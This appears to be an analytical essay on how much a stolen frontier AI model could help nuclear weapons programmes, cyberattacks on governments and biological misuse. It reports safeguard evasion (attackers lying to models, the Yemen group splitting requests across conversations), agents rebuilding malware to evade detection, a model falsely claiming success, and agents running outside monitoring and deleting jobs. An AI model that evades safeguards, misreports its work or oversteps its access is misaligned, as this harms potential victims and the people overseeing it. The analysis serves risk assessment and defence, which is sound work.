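The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, has experts who can judge whether a model's answers about weapons are right. In April 2024 it began trying to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The NNSA later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

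After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, NNSA checked the results, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

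The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. These misses matter less if someone needs a lot of help, because one flag may be enough to make the company look at the account. If each conversation had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping notice, a person who held ten would have about a 41% chance of getting at least one past the classifier, but almost no chance of getting all ten past.

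The test included too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms would be rare in real use. Together, the three figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful, so a test of 300 would have included only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of about 3% could still get all 80 right. Among real customers, harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even that rate would produce many false alarms. Anthropic did find false alarms in practice, when events in the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons with Claude. A further step that reviews flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. At the time of the announcement, it was experimental and monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

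None of this would hinder someone running stolen weights. To learn what a thief would gain, the government has to test models without their safeguards. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to do more of this testing. The centre's parent agency, NIST (2026), says that developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. NIST describes the subject only as national security, so it is unclear how much of the testing concerns nuclear weapons. Anthropic planned to share its approach to the classifier with other developers, who can choose whether to adopt it.

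Anthropic's published judgements about biology don't show how much a stolen model could add to nuclear weapons knowledge, because a model that saves biologists weeks of work may or may not do the same for weapons engineers. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put nuclear risk under the same heading as chemical, biological and radiological risk when it explained its decision to release the model. But its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons.

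Outsiders can check very little of the testing of AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge. In biology, researchers could recruit 153 novices and publish the results. A comparable nuclear trial would need graders who knew the secrets, and they could not say in public which answers were right. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that companies without access to detailed threat information also struggle to design tests or to decide how much ability is too much. The shortage of public evidence that models help with nuclear weapons is therefore only slightly reassuring, and the government's interest in testing them is only weak evidence that they do help.

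### Who would gain most

Most of the states best able to steal a frontier model already have nuclear weapons. Their weapon designers have knowledge that should not be in any model trained on public text, and they can check a model's answers against data from past tests. They could still use a stolen model to write simulation software or search decades of old reports, and could train it further on their own secrets. This would save time, but they could probably build the same weapons without it. The most worrying case may be a country that has simpler nuclear weapons and wants hydrogen bombs, since it already has much of the industry that Warren thought necessary.

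A state without a programme has more to learn, and the harder part is producing fissile material. Technical knowledge can help a great deal with that, as it did when Pakistan used centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan had stolen. A model could train staff, help engineers diagnose faults and plan the work. If a stolen model makes a real difference to any nuclear project, it will probably be to one of this kind, by making an inexperienced workforce more competent.

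Even so, the model could not supply equipment that exporters refuse to sell, or make a large plant easy to hide. Its advice would also be least reliable on the critical steps in production, because the details of those steps are generally secret and the state would have no data of its own to check the advice against. For more ordinary engineering, the state might do nearly as well with an open-weight model, without having to break into a well-defended company or find a thief willing to share a stolen one.

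A terrorist group cannot realistically build a plutonium or enrichment plant, so it would have to steal fissile material or get it from a state. After the attacks of September 2001, Selden looked back on the Nth Country Experiment and thought a terrorist bomb was possible if the group was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. A stolen model could supply some of that technical ability, but the group would still have to obtain the fissile material.

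The Frontier Model Forum held workshops on this problem in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It concluded that the main bottleneck for a malicious group is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous knowledge. Such a group may therefore benefit most from information about how a particular site protects its material. Experts at the workshops thought a model could in theory piece together public details of a facility's layout, operations and suppliers, help plan an attack, or write messages that deceive staff. The same abilities could help someone sabotage a facility and release radiation, which requires no knowledge of weapon design.

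Much of this information is neither secret nor specific to weapons. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open about its operations, which was safer when people had to request documents and read them one by one. A classifier designed to detect questions about weapon design might not flag someone collecting facts about a site's suppliers. Here, though, a thief's advantage over someone with an open-weight model would depend on how well the stolen model reasons and plans, since both people could give their models the same public documents.

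The Forum calls its findings preliminary, and they concern the security of civilian sites, not weapon design. It suggests that testing and strengthening the sites' defences may be more useful than focusing on what models can do. The Nth Country Experiment supports this conclusion, though it is also convenient for the Forum, an industry body whose members make the models. Nuclear sites already use several independent layers of protection, with the strictest around material that could go into a weapon, and even an attacker with an excellent plan would have to get through them.

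## Whether a stolen model could open government systems

A model that has never seen a secret may still help somebody reach it. The weapon designs that should be missing from commercial models exist in government files, and a thief could use a stolen model's hacking ability to go looking for them. Filtering dangerous science out of the training data would not prevent this. What matters is how well governments protect the files, and news reports make that hard to judge because they often merge four separate achievements:

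- finding a flaw, which means spotting a mistake in software or in the way someone has set it up
- making a working intrusion, which means using the flaw to take control of part of a real system
- moving through a network, from that first foothold to the machines that hold valuable information
- reaching an isolated network, one with no connection to the internet, which is where governments do much of their classified work.

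Success at one step of an attack does not imply success at the next. Many flaws are useless to an attacker, and an intruder who controls every internet-connected computer in a ministry may still have no way into its classified network.

### The test of Mythos on classified systems

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, had told him this. Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of frontier models before release, so a dramatic example helped his case, but he also gets intelligence briefings that few people get.

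*The Economist* quoted the remark, and social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, responded that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

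On 23 June an unnamed US official gave a narrower account, saying that Mythos had identified vulnerabilities in classified systems during testing (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that intelligence agencies had run the model against their own systems. It found flaws within hours, but the official did not say that it exploited them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

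If the official is right, some of the most sensitive American systems contain flaws that a commercial model can find in hours. That is worrying, because the people who run those systems had presumably been looking for flaws for years. But the only evidence is the word of one unnamed official and one senator's account of what a general told him. Nobody has published how many systems the agencies tested, how serious the flaws were, how much the human testers helped, or how long a good team would have taken without the model. Nobody has confirmed or disproved Warner's stronger version. Neither account supports the claim that Mythos got in from outside.

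The most important missing detail is where the testers started. They worked for the government and had its permission, so they presumably had access to networks that a foreign state would first have to reach. The test therefore provides some evidence about finding flaws, weaker evidence about working intrusions, and almost none about reaching an isolated network.

### What isolation keeps out

Attackers can sometimes breach isolated networks. The Stuxnet program, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which had years to prepare and help from intelligence agencies. A stolen model could help a state plan such an operation or make better use of a spy's access, but the spy would still have to get that access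 first.

Isolation also hinders AI agents because they rely on feedback. In the known operations against governments, agents tried something, read the result and then tried something else. An agent running in the attacker's data centre cannot do this if no results come back from the target network, so its record against connected systems is a poor guide to what it could do against isolated ones.

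However, isolating a network protects only the information that stays on it. Officials discuss their work by email, and contractors keep plans, invoices and staff lists on ordinary office computers. Under US rules on nuclear secrets, a combination of unclassified facts can be classified, and a model that is good at hacking is probably also good at combining what it finds. A large set of files stolen from connected systems could therefore be more useful than any single document in it.

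This route matters more for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, because less of the useful biology is secret.

### Operations against governments in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in each intrusion. The attackers succeeded in only a few cases, partly because Claude sometimes falsely claimed to have obtained things. Lawfare called the approach "error-prone and noisy, but sometimes successful", and said it looked like an experiment in supporting China's Ministry of State Security.

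The 80% to 90% figure is a share of tasks, and most tasks in an intrusion are routine. The people chose the targets and decided when to go further, which took little time but determined the operation's purpose.

Researchers have described several operations against governments since then:

| Operation in 2026 | Government targets | What the AI did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ministries, embassies and military intelligence, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Much of the work, from finding targets to sorting stolen data | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
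| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Agencies in several regions, among roughly fifty targets of all kinds | Scouted networks, searched for flaws and gathered public documents | Citizen records from one Southeast Asian agency |
| Attack on Taiwan, July | 21 connected government systems | Mapped the systems, then chose and tried ways in | 85 accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records |
| Attack on Thailand's finance ministry, July | One ministry | Ran commands inside the network without human approval | Access to the network, but no proof of stolen documents |

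Anthropic described the Russian and Chinese-speaking groups, both of which had used Claude. It linked the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group. Whenever security software detected one of the Russian group's tools, AI agents rebuilt the tool until the software no longer recognised it. The Chinese-speaking Changsha group, which included two undergraduates, had agents searching for flaws around the clock. Its work on one class of network equipment turned up more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. However, the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, so most of the foreign governments on its list may have faced little more than automated scouting.

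The attack on Taiwan came closest to involving nuclear information. After taking the personnel records, the attackers turned to the island's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to Tom's Hardware. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they "moved into" these organisations, which suggests that they got inside, but Tom's Hardware reports only that they expanded their activity to them. Neither account mentions any stolen nuclear information. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so its safety agency would hold information about civilian sites and materials, which could help someone plan a theft or sabotage but not design a bomb.

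The Israeli company Dream, which discovered the Taiwan operation, called it the first end-to-end autonomous attack on a government. Kevin Surace, a security executive, told SC Media that he preferred "near-autonomous", because people had picked the targets, set the goals and lied to the model about the work to get past its safeguards (*Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*). In November, Google described another operation, by Russian-speaking hackers, as the first fully automated cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Companies define autonomy differently, so more attacks will probably be called the first.

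The ordinary weaknesses the agents exploited matter more than the agents' autonomy. Collin Hogue-Spears, a security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, said the agents "invented nothing new" and got in through familiar failures in how systems check who is using them. Anthropic also wrote that no hacking operation in its report depended on a wholly new technique. AI had supplied labour, so a handful of people could work on dozens of victims at once. This is a greater threat to a ministry with weak passwords than to a classified network, whose operators are more likely to have basic security in place.

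Experienced spies may prefer to use AI less conspicuously. Lawfare describes SilkParasite, a group probably linked to China that spies on governments in Central Asia. The group used AI to support its human hackers rather than having an AI agent run the intrusion. The security company Bitdefender found seven families of the group's remote-access tools, five of them previously undocumented.

### How often the attacks succeed

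The clearest success rate for 2026 comes from an attack on political organisations, not governments. One French-speaking activist used Claude against 42 parties, media outlets, think tanks and related companies, and got inside at least 14 of them. The 2025 campaign broke into only a small number of about thirty targets. But a political party's website is usually much easier to break into than a government agency or a large technology company, so the higher rate is not evidence that attacks became several times more effective in a few months.

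The Russian group obtained mail from at least eight organisations, and Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations. These figures do not give a success rate, because Anthropic does not say whether the second count includes all eight, and the group may have listed some organisations without trying to break into them.

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they overstate how well a typical attacker does. But the most skilful operations may never be discovered. Dream learned about the Taiwan attack from an archive of 1,395 files that it found online. The security company Hunt.io discovered the Thai operation because the attackers had left three folders open to anyone on a server in Hong Kong, according to Playtech's *Un agent AI a atacat singur rețeaua unui minister*. Hunt.io never found out how the attackers first got in. It saw no evidence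 that they took documents, but it could examine only what they had left exposed.

These accounts show that AI-assisted hackers, some of whom probably work for states, can take personal records and email from connected government systems, but none describes an AI agent getting into an isolated network. Hackers stole government records before modern AI too. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Such records can help a spy agency decide whom to recruit, which is one way a break-in on a connected network could eventually lead to a break-in on an isolated one.

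### How large the jump in hacking ability was

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, and said that safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful work. Somebody with a stolen copy of Mythos may therefore be able to do more than the known operations show. How much more depends on how far ahead Mythos was of the models used in those operations.

Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to turn flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice. The test on classified systems gave nearly the opposite impression, since finding flaws was the part the official confirmed.

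More than 100 security specialists were less alarmed in a June 2026 letter to the US government, quoted by the Associated Press. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models for the same work, including open-source ones. They had a reason to play down the danger, because they were asking the government to lift a ban that had cut off their access to Anthropic's newest models. But they also had experience using the models, unlike most commentators.

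Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, seven months ahead of trend. If other developers had kept to the earlier trend, they would have matched it by about November. On that estimate, someone who stole the model in its first week would have had a lead of a little over half a year, and a somewhat longer one over people who use only open-weight models. That is enough time for many intrusions. Building a nuclear weapon takes much longer, but an intruder needs the lead only until the files have been copied.

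### Encryption as a second route

A spy who can read encrypted messages may not have to enter the network. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and governments rely on it whenever sensitive data travels over cables or radio links that others can tap. The protection depends on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve quickly enough to be useful. In 2026, AI models began solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

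On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. National security systems handle intelligence, military command and weapons equipment, or hold classified information, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the NSA's explanation that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

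Many people confused these discoveries with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. That research includes a way for a quantum computer to attack some of the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The method beats older ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and no existing quantum computer could run it on a useful scale. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, attributes the warnings to unpublished advances by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

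Outsiders have tried to work out what the companies found. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the methods that the NSA wanted removed with those it would tolerate for now. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of methods used across the internet, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Schneier later said a reliable source had told him the same about P-256, the most widely used of these curves. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and that he advised people to assume RSA, another very common method, was affected too.

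This is suggestive, but the NSA has not confirmed any of it. Google and Mozilla announced that they were phasing out P-256 in website certificates, but this may not be independent confirmation. Mozilla said it had no inside information about the discoveries, according to UNN's *Google and Mozilla are abandoning the cryptographic standard following an NSA warning*, so it may have been relying on the same clues as everyone else.

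Even if Valsorda is right, the consequences for American classified systems may be limited. The NSA dropped P-256 from its recommended methods in 2015. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that none of the methods the NSA now wants removed is approved for national security systems, so a system that followed the rules would not have depended on them. But the NSA is telling operators to search for unapproved methods, so it is probably not confident that there are none. Contractors and foreign governments may also have relied on these methods much more.

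### Why officials saw no immediate and widespread threat

The NSA issued a calmer assessment the same day with the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* says that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The three bodies had consulted the AI companies but did not publish the reasons for their assessment.

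One possible reason is that the attack takes too much effort to use. Cryptographers call a method broken once somebody finds an attack that takes less effort than the method's designers promised, even if it still takes far too much to be practical. Schneier made a similar point when relaying what his source had said. Another possibility is that very few people know how the attack works. The NSA also suggested that stronger versions of some established methods could serve as a stopgap, which makes little sense if the discoveries defeat everything in use.

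According to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they still wanted businesses to change their methods quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, called the change a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

The joint statement is less reassuring about government secrets than about ordinary internet users' security. If an attack cost millions of dollars per key, it would threaten hardly anyone's bank account, and officials could truthfully say the threat was not widespread. But a state might still pay that much to read one weapons laboratory's messages.

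### Messages recorded years ago

Changing the encryption protects only new messages, because nobody can re-encrypt a copy that another country has already stored. Intelligence agencies collect encrypted traffic that they cannot yet read and keep it in the hope of reading it later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes this practice under its usual name, "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA said that adversaries were already doing this.

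How much this matters depends on how long a secret keeps its value. A ship's position is worthless within days, but a nuclear weapon design can be worth stealing 50 years after it was drawn. If a state recorded a new design in encrypted form in 2015 and became able to decrypt it in 2035, the design would still have 30 of its 50 useful years left. A personnel file from 2015 might still identify people worth blackmailing, but most diplomatic messages from that year would be of only historical interest.

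Such an archive would not contain a document that never left an isolated network, unless the network sent it between sites over a link that someone could tap. A recording is also useless if the new discoveries do not affect the encryption that protects it. Outsiders do not know what foreign states have recorded or which encryption methods protected it, so they cannot estimate how many weapons secrets are at risk.

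The official timetable for replacing old encryption runs for years. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to change their key exchange methods by 2030 and their digital signatures by 2031, with the rest following by 2035. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* describes the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Both dates were set before the warning, and the US standards agency has since promised a faster schedule for retiring the old methods. New equipment for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, but some existing hardware cannot be upgraded and will have to be replaced.

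A thief who had the model but not the companies' notes on the discovery might run the model until it found the attack again, which would be easier now that the NSA has revealed that there is something to find. Using the attack might also take a great deal of computing power. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, with its large staff of mathematicians, knew of the weaknesses before the AI companies did, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer. Agencies of other large states may already have known of them, and any that did would learn nothing new about these particular methods from a stolen model.

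### What a stolen copy adds for a state with skilled hackers

Large states have been breaking into ordinary government offices for decades and do not need a stolen model to do it. The attack on Taiwan shows that attackers can now do much of the work with agent software that anyone can download. Dream could not tell which model powered the agents, so it is unclear whether an open-weight model would have been good enough. For targets with familiar weaknesses, model theft probably adds little risk.

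The advantage of a stolen model is larger against well-defended targets, where an attacker may need a flaw that nobody else has found and a reliable way to use it. According to Epoch AI, the best models have improved most at turning flaws into attacks. Their developers' safeguards are meant to withhold that ability. A state with a stolen copy could remove the refusals and set thousands of agents to work on the equipment that protects a single ministry. Its experts could check the results, much as trained biologists are better than beginners at catching a model's mistakes.

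Some attackers evidently think a better model is worth considerable effort. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The group wanted access to the model rather than its weights, and its interest does not prove that the model would have helped much. But its members had already used AI in real intrusions, so their judgement is some evidence that it would have.

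A stolen model would also give attackers privacy. Anthropic could describe the Russian espionage group's targets and tools in such detail because the group had run its operation through Claude. If the group had used a stolen copy, the victims and their security companies would have had to find this out from traces on their own networks.

A stolen copy would make the biggest difference to a small state or a group with few skilled people. AI has already narrowed the gap between them and large states in attacks on connected systems. For example, two students and their colleagues could use it to scout the networks of several governments. But such a state or group would probably have to get the copy from whoever stole it.

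### What defenders gain from the same models

The agencies that ran Mythos on their classified systems could fix the flaws it found, which is the main reason to think that better hacking models may end up helping defenders. A defender can show the model a system's full design and test it openly, whereas an attacker has to work with partial information and try not to set off alarms. Once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it on that system again, whichever model they have.

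Defenders do not automatically have the advantage, because flaws take longer to fix than to find. They have to repair thousands of machines because an attacker needs only one open flaw, and some of those machines are too old to update or too important to switch off. The NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor any system whose encryption they could not fix at once. Soghoian worries that rushing to change encryption could itself take important systems down.

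AI also affects how easily defenders notice an attack. Security companies circulate lists of known malicious software, which used to force attackers to start again, but this is less useful against the Russian group's tools because they rebuild themselves. Yet automated attacks have tended to be easy to notice. Google found that the agents in the operation it described in November were faster but less stealthy, and the agent in Thailand's finance ministry left such detailed logs that researchers could follow much of what it had done. A careful state could tell its agents to work more slowly to avoid detection, but it would lose some of the speed that made them attractive.

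The timing of a theft matters a lot to defenders. While only the developer has a new model, it can warn governments and software companies about the flaws the model finds and give them time to make repairs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with encryption. A thief who copied the model in its first weeks would have it before most of those flaws were fixed. By the following year, defenders who had used the same model well would have fixed many of them, and the thief would need a newer model.

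## Why discovery after a theft may come too late

A company that finds an intruder in its network can usually limit the damage by throwing the intruder out. This does not work once somebody has copied a model's weights, because the thief keeps the file. The company can prevent the loss only while the copying is still going on, when the thief has an incomplete file that is of little use. Discovery therefore comes in time only if

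time to notice the copying + time to stop it < time to copy the weights.

A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, fills a terabyte (eight trillion bits) at one byte per parameter. A link that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can copy it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the security team needs 90 minutes to shut an intruder out, it has to notice the copying within the first 43 minutes.

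Most organisations take far longer to notice an intruder. Security specialists call the time between an intruder's entry and discovery the dwell time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which is based on investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, puts the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11. In that time, the link in the example could carry the whole file about 150 times.

The comparison is a little unfair to defenders. Dwell time starts when the intruder gets in, but the copying can't start until the intruder has found the weights and gained permission to read them, and defenders might notice any of those earlier steps. Those steps can be quick, though. Anthropic described criminals who went from one stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. With 2.2 hours for the copying, the total is a little over five hours. A leading AI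 developer should be harder to break into than that company was, so five hours is probably close to the worst case.

Developers can also slow the copying by limiting outgoing data, but even at one megabyte per second, the copying would finish within the median dwell time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, lists ten protections for Anthropic's weights, starting with such limits and including approval by two people before anyone gets access. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell how long the limits would delay a thief.

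### How long spies stay hidden

The 14-day median covers intruders of every kind, including criminals who reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. For espionage, Kutscher gives a median of 122 days. For a terabyte to take that long to copy, a developer would have to limit outgoing data to about 95 kilobytes per second on every route a thief could use. That might be possible for a vault that stores unreleased models, but not for machines that serve millions of customers.

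Spies who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, according to Kutscher, partly because it runs on network equipment that ordinary security software does not monitor. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. A company that discovered such an intruder on day 400 would have no record of the first 310 days, so it might not know what the intruder took. An AI developer in this position would have to decide whether to warn the government without knowing whether its model had been stolen.

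The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) argues that ordinary logs are of little help when somebody steals a model. This is convincing for distillation, where the attacker uses the service as its developer designed it, but less so for weight theft, because the transfer of a terabyte out of the company's network should show up in network records if the company has kept them.

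Mandiant's figures cover only discovered intrusions, so they leave out the most successful ones. They also describe organisations in general, and AI developers may be more watchful than most.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations and were first alerted by someone else in the rest. A bank often learns that card numbers were stolen when customers report fraud. A state that runs a stolen model on its own machines creates no comparable sign, so a developer that misses the copying may never learn of the theft.

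### When late discovery still limits the harm

An outsider who uses a model without authorisation can collect answers only for as long as the access lasts, so a developer that cuts it off late still prevents further losses. Suppose the outsider gets 500 useful answers a day. Discovery after one week instead of two would halve the loss, from 7,000 answers to 3,500. Once a thief has copied the weights, however, the thief has the whole model, and discovering the theft after one week instead of two does not reduce the loss.

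This advantage is smaller if the harm depends on only a few answers. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic argued that a model can give meaningful help with a biological weapon only through repeated conversations over weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a single conversation could help substantially if a group is stuck at one point.

They may both be right, but about different people. A beginner has trouble with nearly every step and would need the model throughout, while a trained team that lacks one piece of knowledge might need it for only an afternoon. Most of the users Anthropic has caught, even the trained ones, were more like the beginner. The bird flu researcher, for example, relied on Claude for several weeks. But a user who asked one question and left would have been much harder to catch, so the known cases are a biased sample.

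### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

Outsiders got into Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly since the announcement. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

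One member of the group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where the model was hosted with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Its members reportedly wanted to try unreleased models and had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

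Anthropic's Risk Report describes a very similar incident. The Next Web reports that, after an outside tip in April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to get an API key. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not get any weights or customer data.

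The two accounts probably describe one event. In both, the breach happened in April in a contractor's systems, and Anthropic learned of it from outside the company. Outsiders could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, the time between its announcement and Bloomberg's story. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) also mentions that the forum group exploited contractors' shared accounts and API keys.

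The accounts differ on some details. Hackread describes contractors who test security, whereas the Risk Report describes contractors who label data. The press reports emphasise a lucky guess about the model's location, while the Risk Report emphasises a flaw and a key, although the group may have needed both. No published account connects the incident in the press reports with the one in the Risk Report, so they may have been separate. That would be worse for Anthropic, because two sets of outsiders would have reached the same restricted model in one month.

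Either way, the access lasted about two weeks and ended 90 minutes after Anthropic learned of it. Even a response that fast would be slow if someone were copying weights, because the link in the earlier example can carry two-thirds of a terabyte in 90 minutes.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told *Fortune* that if a random online forum could get into Mythos, China had already done so. The forum group's success suggests that China could have got in, but is not evidence that it did. Anthropic could at least check what the contractors had done, because it had logs of their conversations. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that they had used the model for biological weapons, and he would have worried most about distillation.

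### Eleven months without biological classifiers

A longer failure came to light that same month. Anthropic pays outside companies to supply people who talk to its models and rate the answers for use in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges.

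The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody reviewing the flags could have noticed the problem. The outside companies had vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

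Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could check for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the safeguard tests, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes.

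This is fairly reassuring about what happened, provided that Sonnet 5 did not miss much, but less so about Anthropic's ability to notice problems. The company published its February Risk Report while the gap was open and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also concluded that similar undiscovered problems are now more likely. If a model's weights were stolen, Anthropic would have no transcripts of the stolen model's use to review.

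Anthropic has been slow to notice other failures too. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar (2026) complained that an incident in which its models acted outside a test had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In another case, an employee's AI agents were running outside the company's monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff learned about the agents because of the deletions, but copying a file causes no such damage to alert them.

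These cases suggest that a leading developer can take weeks or months to notice a serious problem, and that the first warning often comes from outside the company or by accident. None of them was a theft, though, and the systems that monitor a model's conversations are different from those that protect its weights. Anthropic also publishes more about its failures than its competitors do, so the list does not show that it is worse than they are.

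### The missile software in Yemen

Even when a developer catches someone misusing its model, the user may already have what they need. Anthropic described a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group was also working on longer-range missiles, including one intended to fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The National identifies the group as the Houthis, who control much of the region.

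Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests. The group got around the safeguards by hiding the software's purpose and dividing the work among many conversations. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs offline without Claude. David Reis of the security company Alice told The National that platforms and investigators "lose track" once something goes offline. Anthropic's September report contains a similar case, a surveillance system that also ran on local models. Banning the operator's account did not affect the system already in use, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

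The ban in Yemen still did some good. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon, and the group lost access to the assistant it had turned to when its test failed. With a stolen copy of the model, the group could have kept asking it for help until the rocket worked.

### The centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took

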